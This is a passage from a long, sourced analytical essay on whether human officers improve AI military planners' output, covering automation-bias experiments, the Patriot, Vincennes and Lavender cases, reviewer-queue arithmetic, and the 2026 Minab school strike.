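The study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice or from thinking harder the second time. But it is some evidence that people can learn to understand strategies no person would have thought of. Go players now study AlphaGo Zero's openings, which also suggests this. During quiet periods, an army could show its officers unusual machine plans that succeeded in exercises, so that fewer such plans seem bizarre when a decision is urgent.

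A planner's strange ideas, unlike AlphaZero's, may work only in its simulator. Officers who learned from a simulator that left out hospitals could become comfortable with plans to burn fuel depots. They would reject fewer good plans, but they might also catch fewer bad ones. The training would have to include strange plans that failed and explain why.

### Measuring it with military plans

The DASH figures compare software with people. They don't measure how many good plans there would have been if an officer had reviewed the software's output, or how many of her rejections would have been right. An army would need both figures before applying the formula to its own planner.

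A military exercise could test whether human reviewers improve a machine's plans. Officers would accept or reject each plan, and the staff would draft a replacement for each rejected one. The organisers would then wargame all the plans, including the rejected ones, in front of judges who didn't know where each had come from. This would avoid the missing outcomes that complicate the bail studies, although the results would be only as realistic as the wargame.

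An officer's review would be harder to test with a very good planner. If 97 per cent of the planner's plans were good, 100 plans would include about three bad ones. An officer who caught two of the three might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 10 to 99 per cent. The organisers would need to run thousands of plans or insert flawed ones. Inserting them would be much cheaper, but the officers would face only the kinds of mistake that somebody had already thought of.

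## Whether human reviewers really check

Officers will probably check each plan carefully in an exercise that they know is testing their judgment, but they may check much less in a headquarters where the machine planner has been right for weeks. Psychologists who study automation bias distinguish commission errors, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong recommendation despite having better information available, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning.

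The officer at the river could make either error. Suppose the planner lists the fuel depot as purely military, while a report on her desk describes the hospital's generators. If she approves the stranding plan without connecting the two, she makes a commission error. If she has no such report and doesn't telephone the town because the planner has raised no warning, she makes an omission error. Omission errors are probably harder to find afterwards, because an unasked question leaves no record.

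### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

Both errors became well known through flight-simulator experiments in the 1990s. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes one that she and two colleagues published in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid that told them which button to press and when. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

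The students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it hadn't announced, while the students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six.

The aid was still useful overall, as the scores show.

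| Who responds | Correct responses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Students without the aid | 83.7 |
| The aid's instructions, followed exactly | 88 |
| Students with the aid | 88.7 |
| Students with the aid, if they had handled its 12 failures as well as the others did | about 95 |

The 95 in the last row combines two of Skitka's results. Students with the aid responded correctly to 83 of the 88 events it got right, and students without it handled nearly all of the other 12 correctly. The 95 is probably a little high, because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as a success. So automation bias led the students with the aid to get about six fewer events in a hundred right. They still did better than people alone, but their checking added less than one correct response per hundred events to what simply obeying the aid would have achieved.

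Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, but nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that the display's message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They knew the rule but didn't apply it, so officers' accounts of their own checking may not match what they do.

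### Why people stop checking

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, attribute both errors to people using a machine's prompts instead of looking for information themselves. One explanation is that checking takes effort. Another is that people tend to work less hard in a group, and they may treat the computer as another member of the team. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds. People may also defer to a computer as they would to a person in authority, because they assume it knows more than they do.

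People can fail to check a machine even when they think it makes mistakes. The students in Skitka's study guessed, on average, that the aid worked properly about 82 per cent of the time, when the real figure was 94 per cent, yet they still failed to check it.

Checking a machine's work seems pointless when the machine rarely makes mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found that people made more checking errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer may therefore catch a smaller share of a machine planner's mistakes as the planner improves.

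Workload probably adds to the problem, as Hill and Gerras expect. The students in Skitka's study had to keep the target centred constantly, and the aid didn't make the work feel easier.

People also lose skills they don't practise. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", which is that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her point to AI agents. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's steps stop paying attention to them. They also cite evidence that experienced programmers assume an agent will do what its plan describes. Theirs is a position paper that draws mostly on civilian work, but an officer who approves the stranding plan makes the same assumption if she expects the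 software that runs the forty missions to keep to the plan she read.

### Experiments with military tasks

The largest experiment is in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. They did so 23 per cent of the time.

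In Horowitz and Kahn's study, how often participants changed their answers after advice from an AI depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. With other factors held constant, those with the least background in AI switched 20 per cent of the time, those with some background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while learning more makes them aware of its limits. Their evidence for this is limited because switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so these rates measure how much people relied on AI, not how often it misled them. The figure for those with the most background also depends on few people, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1.

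In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, where a person could check the advice against the picture. They adjusted for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI, and found that the cadets switched to a wrong answer in about 8 per cent of the rounds with wrong advice, compared with 18 per cent for the civilians.

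The cadets' training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it. The civilians took part three years earlier, before ChatGPT was widely used. They also identified only 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, about what guessing would give, while the cadets identified 77 per cent.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and treats this as algorithm aversion. That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. The same problem could hide some automation bias, since a cadet who had already given the wrong answer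 the AI recommended couldn't switch to it.

People did far worse in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had. A robot that had told them it could make mistakes then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

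In the first experiment, 135 people met the robot in person or on a screen. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In the second, 423 people took part online. They reversed their answer 67 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. A robot that looked and behaved like a person was only slightly more persuasive than a machine that displayed text.

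| Participants | Could they check the advice? | How often they followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka's students | Yes, but they were busy | 65% of wrong instructions |
| West Point cadets | Yes, in a few seconds | 8% of rounds with wrong advice |
| Comparable civilians | Yes, in a few seconds | 18% of rounds with wrong advice |
| Holbrook's first group | No | 58% of random disagreements |
| Holbrook's second group | No | 67% of random disagreements |

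The percentages measure slightly different things, but the gap between the cadets and Holbrook's participants is too wide for that to be the whole explanation. The cadets could look again at the aircraft's wing and tail, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. The participants who reversed their answers had been less confident in them (about 50 on a scale of 100) than those who didn't (about 66). Following advice is reasonable when you are unsure and think the adviser is competent, but they were wrong to assume that the robot was. The officer at the river is more like Holbrook's participants than the cadets, because she can't look at a picture to see whether a brigade without fuel will surrender.

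None of these experiments tested serving officers, and Holbrook and colleagues point out that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers on military ethical decisions, found much more suspicion. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and no participant mentioned following the robot blindly. But these are participants' own accounts of their reasons, and the pilots' questionnaire is a reason to be careful with such accounts. People may also be more sceptical of a machine's moral advice than of the facts it gives them.

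There is less evidence about officers who use language models, and no published experiment has measured how often they approve a model's flawed campaign plan. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports a January 2026 study from the Wharton business school in which people relied on a language model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". According to the article, there was little sign that the Pentagon was monitoring how such tools affect the people who use them. A company official also said Anthropic had not confirmed that its model was reliable enough to compile target lists.

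### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The pilot of another American fighter bombed a Patriot's radar after it tracked the plane by mistake, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The batteries also appear to have destroyed nine Iraqi missiles. Breaking Defense counts 11 launches in all, so nearly one in five hit a friendly aircraft.

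The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriot batteries worked largely automatically and that their operators "were trained to trust the system's software", as quoted in MIT Technology Review. That would have suited a heavy missile attack. But Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that in the first 30 days there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have countered and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, there would be about four false alarms for every nine real ones. A crew that had trained mainly against missiles might expect nearly every alarm to be real.

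The Army had also spent 12 years training the crews' officers to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

A reviewer needs independent information as well as the will to use it. Even a suspicious crew would have had little to check the software against, because the system for telling friends from enemies worked badly and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft.

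SpaceNews reports that the inquiry found the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have done more to choose targets. Yet the F-18 was lost after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people in control. In a 2017 CNAS paper on Patriot's record, John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode.

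*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, the radar and combat system on its warships. It concludes that two organisations can use the same technology differently, and that training, doctrine and procedures can build in automation bias. It adds that mishaps can still happen even where an organisation has reduced the bias.

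Even well-trained operators can't catch every fault. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes another Patriot failure, in which the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a repair, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Better contact between the programmers and the soldiers would have helped more than greater alertness from the crew.

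### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Navy investigators found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew had reported that it was descending, and one had reported a military code. The captain believed that an Iranian fighter was about to attack his ship.

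Later accounts of the Vincennes incident contradict each other. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected its output. The Stanley Center writes that Aegis identified a fighter and that the crew trusted it too much. The recorded data fit the first account better, although Aegis supplied only the height and the code, and the crew had to work out what they meant. People under great stress misread data that the machine had recorded correctly, so the incident is not a good example of automation bias.

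A machine acting alone might also have shot down the airliner, since nobody knows what rule it would have followed for an unidentified aircraft flying towards a ship in battle. The software's makers may also share some of the blame. The Stanley Center mentions the complexity of the display, and Ding lists the Vincennes among accidents that flaws in buying and developing software contributed to.

### Lavender in Gaza

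In April 2024 two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that they said marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew the software was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If these accounts are accurate, his check could have caught a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who merely had a militant's name or phone.

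The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The last point describes a rule, which an officer could have broken.

The six officers are anonymous, so outsiders can't confirm what jobs they held or how many targets they handled. They also can't tell whether 20 seconds was typical, or whether someone else had already examined the same target for longer. Without records of what the military's analysts did, they can't check its account either. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. They cite a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, and write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

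If that is right, the main decision was where to set the threshold, much as in Santoro's white van example. Commanders who knowingly accepted one wrong target in ten would have been choosing whose lives to risk, not showing automation bias. More careful reviewers at the end of the process could have changed that choice only by rejecting targets that met the commanders' standard.

### A reviewer who always agrees

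If an officer approves every plan, her review only adds delay, which weakens the case for human review. But her approvals equally weaken the claim that reviewers block a machine's best plans, since she never rejects one.

Partial inattention can also leave the threshold at which review becomes worthwhile unchanged. In the earlier example of a planner that is right 97 per cent of the time, with no other plan to fall back on, review was worthwhile once a bad plan did about four times as much harm as a good plan did good. If the officer's catch rate falls from 80 to 20 per cent and she still rejects 10 per cent of the good plans, the threshold rises to about 16 times. But if her rejections of good plans also fall by three-quarters, to 2.5 per cent, it stays at about four. The threshold therefore depends on whether inattention reduces her rejections of bad plans by a larger proportion than her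 rejections of good ones, and none of these experiments measured that for plans.

Hill and Blair expect an officer to reject what she can't follow, but Holbrook's participants were more likely to give in to the robot when they were unsure. An officer who has never seen a brigade stranded might therefore defer to the planner. The comparison isn't exact, because the robot gave ordinary answers to a yes-or-no question, and a bizarre plan might provoke more suspicion. She could also distrust strange plans and check familiar ones carelessly, in which case she would block some of the best plans and approve most of the bad ones.

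Sometimes an organisation decides that human input makes things worse and tells people not to interfere. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from aircraft carriers. The Navy tells them to watch closely but keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the computer sets the angle better than they can. This is more honest than asking for an approval that nobody takes seriously, but it still relies on people to monitor the machine, and Skitka's students were bad at noticing what their aid had missed.

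### Remedies that researchers have tested

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. All had an aid that gave six wrong instructions, but she varied what they learned beforehand.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to make these two errors | 2.59 |

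Only the third kind of training made a statistically significant difference. It reduced commission errors by about a third but had no effect on omission errors. The students still followed more than 40 per cent of the wrong instructions, although they had finished the training only minutes earlier. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding a second crew member, although both people were responsible for monitoring. An army that requires two officers to sign each plan may therefore gain less than it expects, particularly if each officer assumes the other has checked.

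Telling people how reliable a machine is can change how much they rely on it. The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested. The comparable civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' response was sensible, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. In practice, such a description would help only if the army had measured the planner's reliability in conditions like those at the river. Kahn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that designs work best when they make people check an answer independently, and that some explanations increase misplaced trust.

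Talbert proposes another remedy, which is to ask for the person's own judgment first. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people agree with an AI more often if they see its answer before forming their own. Holbrook and colleagues mention an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar measures, meant to make people think before accepting advice, reduced overtrust. But their own participants judged first, and most still changed their minds when the robot disagreed. Neither they nor Horowitz and Kahn included a group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell from their results how much the order mattered.

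Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds is a quarter of the time the Israeli officer said he took. A minimum time gives people a chance to check, but it doesn't provide the information or tools they need to do so.

Before opening the planner's list, the officer at the river could do more than choose between two plans. She could also write down what she needs to know about the depot and whom she could ask. She might then telephone the town even if the planner gave no warning. None of the experiments tested this, but it is aimed at omission errors, which Skitka's training didn't reduce.

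## What the time taken by human review costs and buys

The formula for when review is worthwhile included D, the lives lost because review takes time, but the river table set D at zero. That was roughly right for the officer at the river, because telephoning the town about the depot would take perhaps ten minutes of her six hours. A sailor with a missile heading for his ship has no time to telephone anyone, so a single argument about "the delay from human review" will probably be wrong about one of these cases.

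### Eighteen minutes saved, five given back

Suppose a strike takes 60 minutes from the first report of a target to the explosion. Planning takes 19 of those minutes, about what people needed in the Air Force's DASH-3 trial, and the other 41 are spent on tasks such as confirming the target and getting aircraft to it. Software that plans in one minute cuts the total to 42 minutes. A five-minute human review raises it to 47, which is still 13 minutes faster than without the software. The review would have to take 18 minutes to bring the total back to 60.

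The software plans 19 times as fast as people, but the whole strike is only about 1.4 times as fast, because the other steps still take 41 minutes. Planning 400 times as fast would save less than one more minute. The time spent on review matters more if the army also speeds up everything else.

| Other work | Total without review | Total with a 5-minute review | Share of the total spent on review |
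|---|---|---|---|
| 41 minutes | 42 minutes | 47 minutes | 11% |
| 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 16 minutes | 31% |
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 7 minutes | 71% |

The Pentagon says it is moving down this table. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that the Pentagon's software had helped US forces in Iran "compress targeting timelines from days into seconds". He can't have meant the whole strike, since a cruise missile's flight alone may take an hour. He also says that the time needed to coordinate targeting across the region fell from weeks to hours. Stanley runs the office that supplies the software, and he gives no figures on errors.

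The table also assumes that everything else stops while the officer thinks. If the aircraft take off while she is still checking, and she finishes before they release their weapons, her five minutes add nothing to the total. Checking while the action is under way works only if she can still call it off.

### A queue for one reviewer

A reviewer who needs five minutes per case can handle 12 an hour. One might expect her to cope easily with 11. But cases don't arrive at neat intervals, and some take longer to review than others. If both the arrivals and the review times vary at random in the standard way, the average case takes

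60 / (12 − arrivals per hour) minutes

including the five minutes of review itself.

| Cases arriving per hour | Average time per case |
|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes |
| 9 | 20 minutes |
| 11 | 60 minutes |
| 12 or more | No limit; the backlog keeps growing |

At 11 cases an hour, the reviewer has about five idle minutes. She can't save them for later, so when several cases arrive together, she has little spare time to catch up.

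This supports part of what Hill and Gerras predict about bottlenecks. A headquarters that copes well at nine cases an hour can be in serious trouble at 11, with little warning. But their claim that review must fail in high-intensity war follows only if the number of reviewers, the length of a review and the number of cases all stay the same.

An army can change all three. At 11 cases an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue cuts the average time from 60 minutes to about six. But if the first reviewer works carelessly and halves her checking time to two and a half minutes, the average falls to under five minutes, and the army doesn't have to pay anyone else. A commander who looks only at the speed of the queue would therefore prefer careless checking to a second reviewer.

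*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the US war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is about 14 an hour. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that more than 1,000 of those were struck in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. A single reviewer spending five minutes on each target would have fallen behind at either rate. Five reviewers on duty at once could have kept up even on the first day, which would take 15 people working eight-hour shifts.

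Five minutes may be far too short to check a target properly. If each target needs an hour, the first day requires at least 125 people and the whole campaign an average of about 43. The US armed forces have more than a million members, which is enough people, but few of them have the right training. Erik Kurilla, a former head of US Central Command, said the command had built a system that could strike over a thousand targets a day. KTVZ, an Oregon broadcaster, reports that more data also meant more people to review and approve targets.

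More reviewers won't settle whether a thousand strikes add up to a sensible campaign, because somebody has to consider them together.

Another reply is to use a software filter that passes routine cases and sends people only the doubtful ones. Halving the flow to reviewers from 11 cases an hour to 5.5 cuts the average time per case from 60 minutes to about nine. But a filter that relies on the planner's own records will pass a school that those records wrongly list as a barracks.

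The attacker can also choose fewer targets. Dropping from 11 an hour to nine cuts the average time to 20 minutes. This weakens the attack if the extra targets mattered, but a government can decide to accept that. Many targets also don't arrive at random. Armies keep lists of fixed sites for years, and they can check a building long before anyone orders an attack on it. The queue describes mobile targets, such as the brigade's fuel trucks, much better.

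### Seconds at sea

A defender can't control how many missiles an attacker fires. A ship's radar can't detect a missile skimming the waves until it comes over the horizon. If the antenna is 20 metres up and the missile flies at five metres, that happens about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile arrives about 90 seconds later. At 800 metres a second, it takes about 35 seconds.

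Navies have therefore used automatic modes for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US warships have carried since about 1980, can find, track and fire at a missile without a separate order for each shot. The larger Aegis system also has an automatic mode.

Mistakes happen whether or not these modes are on. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Its Phalanx was not in automatic mode, though the ship's superstructure may have blocked the gun's view anyway. In 1991 another frigate's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released as a decoy, and some rounds hit the Missouri.

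Automatic defence is still easier to accept than automatic attack. The gun protects one ship for a short time, and it shoots mostly at objects with nobody on board. The captain decides when to switch it on, so human judgment comes first, much as Santoro wants. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases in this way from its senior-level reviews. Americans for Responsible Innovation distinguishes such confined air defence from proposals for autonomous AI targeting in ground operations and cities, where the software's behaviour is harder to predict.

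Campaign planning is at the other end of the scale. US Army doctrine tells a headquarters to use no more than a third of the available time for planning and leave the rest to its subordinate units. If the brigade will reach the river in 18 hours, the headquarters gets six. If the staff take four hours to draft the plans, the officer has two hours to judge them. If a machine planner drafts them in a minute, she has almost six, and the jamming crews still get their 12.

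The commander can therefore use the time saved by a faster planner for a slower review, but may prefer to attack four hours sooner.

### Whether the faster side wins

People who want to shorten or remove human approval often cite John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. He described fighting as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients itself (makes sense of what it observed), decides and acts. A pilot who gets through the cycle faster than his opponent can change the situation while the opponent is still responding to the previous one, so the opponent's moves fit the situation less and less well.

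Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, gives the usual conclusion that the side that completes the loop fastest has an advantage. The Cipher Brief's opinion article builds on this, arguing that software can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing but can't speed up a human decision, so the person at that step limits how fast the whole loop can run.

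Boyd himself considered orientation the most important part of the cycle. An officer who spends an hour finding out what the depot supplies is still orienting, even if that hour is labelled "approval" on a flow chart. An army that cut the hour would finish the cycle sooner but understand the situation at the river less well.

Speed also helps less when the results of an action take time to appear. In a dogfight, a pilot sees at once whether a turn has worked. But suppose the brigade takes six hours to run out of fuel. A planner that revised its plan every ten minutes would make 36 revisions before anyone knew whether the first plan was working, mostly in response to noise. It might do better to leave the plan alone and react quickly only to the few things that change quickly, such as the positions of the trucks.

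The war with Iran is poor evidence on this dispute. Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor, said that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (quoted in Klare). But the United States had far more aircraft and missiles than Iran, so we can't tell from the results how much the speed contributed. Georgia Tech (2026) traces the American performance in Venezuela and Iran to decades of trial and error in gathering intelligence, weighing options and assessing bomb damage. If that is right, the fast cycle depends on a lot of slow work that people did beforehand.

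### What an extra hour is worth

Waiting allows time for new information to arrive. In the invented river crossings, 20 in 100 machine plans are based on a mistake, and each of those leads to 40 more deaths than the staff's plan would. Suppose each extra hour of checking has a one-in-ten chance of exposing such a mistake. An extra hour then saves 0.2 × 0.1 × 40 = 0.8 lives on average.

If the same hour lowers the chance of stopping the brigade by one percentage point, it also adds expected deaths equal to a hundredth of those that would follow a crossing. The officer should wait if a crossing would lead to fewer than 80 further deaths, and act if it would lead to more. But if none of her units can move before dark anyway, the delay does no harm and she may as well use the hour.

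Review also gives the enemy time. He can move his fuel, as in the earlier example of the empty trucks, or change his mind. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers leaned at first towards bombing the missile sites. After several days of secret argument, they chose a naval blockade, which left the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, room to withdraw. A planner told on the first day to destroy the missiles could have produced an excellent bombing plan within a minute, but no one knows how the Soviet Union would have responded.

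### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that monitored early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He told them it was a false alarm.

He later explained that he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new system, and that the ground radars showed nothing. He also said he had not been sure. The radars still showed nothing in the minutes that followed, when real missiles would have come into view. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

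Like the officer at the river, Petrov had evidence from outside the system he was judging, and a short wait produced more of it. With only the satellite data, he would have gained little by waiting longer.

In other ways the comparison is weak. Petrov was judging a warning rather than a plan. He couldn't have launched anything, and his superiors might have waited for the radars whatever he told them, so we can't be certain that he prevented a war. His possible mistakes were also very unequal. Believing a false alarm could have led to a nuclear war, while doubting a real one for ten minutes would probably have left the Soviet Union able to retaliate. At the river, rejecting a good plan and approving a bad one both meant dozens of deaths.

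His story is famous because he was right. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two soldiers at a radar station in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft. The officer on duty assumed they were American bombers due that morning and told the men not to worry, but they were Japanese aircraft on their way to Pearl Harbor. The officer had also used outside knowledge to overrule a machine's evidence. These two cases don't show how often such judgments are right.

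### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the main US share index, the Dow Jones, fell by about 9 per cent during the afternoon, much of it within a few minutes, and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. American regulators traced the crash to a fund that was selling futures contracts worth about $4 billion in an already unsettled market. The fund's program set the speed of its sales according to trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster.

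Scharre has warned of a military equivalent, a "flash war". Two countries might each deploy automated systems that behave sensibly in tests against their own side's forces. When the systems met, each might respond to the other's responses, and fighting could escalate before anyone understood why. Each government might think the other had chosen the war, even though neither had.

In 2010, the exchange's computer stopped the fall by halting trading in the futures contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. No person had to approve each trade. The crash is therefore better evidence for building automatic pauses and limits into a system than for having an officer review every decision.

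The company that ran that market could also halt everyone trading in it, but nobody can halt two armies at once, and a side that paused alone might lose ships. After the crash, the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but a military strike can't be undone. A flash war could therefore do far more damage than a flash crash. It would probably also spread more slowly in most kinds of fighting, because brigades and aircraft take minutes or hours to move and run out of fuel and ammunition. Scharre's warning applies best to cyberattacks and missile exchanges. It applies to the river only if both sides' planners can send orders straight to their forces. A person who had to approve each new plan would break the chain of reactions.

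### What the software did in Iran

The US military's main targeting software in Iran was the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications in one display. According to Klare, Maven also picks the unit best placed to strike a target and drafts a course of action for it, including the direction of attack and the weapons. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) also says AI helped prioritise targets and assemble groups of aircraft and weapons to strike them.

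These plans are for strikes and correspond to the forty missions at the river. None of these accounts describes software choosing the campaign's aims. Officials insist that people made the decisions to strike. Lyngaas reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth told a Senate committee, "AI is not making lethal decisions."

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Some earlier accounts gave higher figures.

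People disagreed from the start about AI's part in the strike. In March, officials told the New York Times that human error, not new technology, had probably caused the mistake. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Neither the officials nor the developer had a completed investigation to rely on.

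In October, Bloomberg published an account from officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry of why the main targeting database still listed the school as part of a military compound. The site had once belonged to the compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* gives the dates. By 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound. Images from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 a US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. Others looked at the building again in later years, but nobody corrected the entry.

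The officials also said that the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for final checks on targets, and that the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Fewer reviewers therefore had more cases to check. The Hindustan Times reports that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence, which it didn't do. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

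The database error is fairly well established because the satellite images support the officials' account. The claim of excessive reliance on Maven rests on unnamed officials describing a report that the Pentagon has not released. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. Maven was generating and ranking targets during the campaign, so it may have added the school to a target list or raised its ranking, but this is speculation.

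It also isn't clear that more time would have saved the children. An officer who reread the database for an hour instead of five minutes would have found the same wrong entry, but one who spent those five minutes looking at a recent satellite picture might well have noticed the football pitch. Checking 1,000 targets this way would take about 83 hours of work, or a day for ten people. It wouldn't catch every mistake, because many civilian buildings look ordinary from above. But the United States didn't have to strike that building that morning to stop an incoming missile, and waiting until the next day would probably have done little harm.

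The Cipher Brief gives a civilian example of review that takes time without any benefit. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government computer systems. To satisfy Pentagon rules, it hired Americans to enter the engineers' changes. These "digital escorts" often didn't understand the changes, so they let them through, and more time would not have helped.

Minab is evidence against last-minute approval as a safeguard, at least as Central Command practised it that day. It doesn't support removing people, because a machine acting alone would have relied on the same wrong database entry. A machine with better data might have done better than the people did. Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind each target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

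Others blame the government whatever role the software played. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Hindustan Times reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission, whose findings are not binding, later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

### The hearing of 16 September

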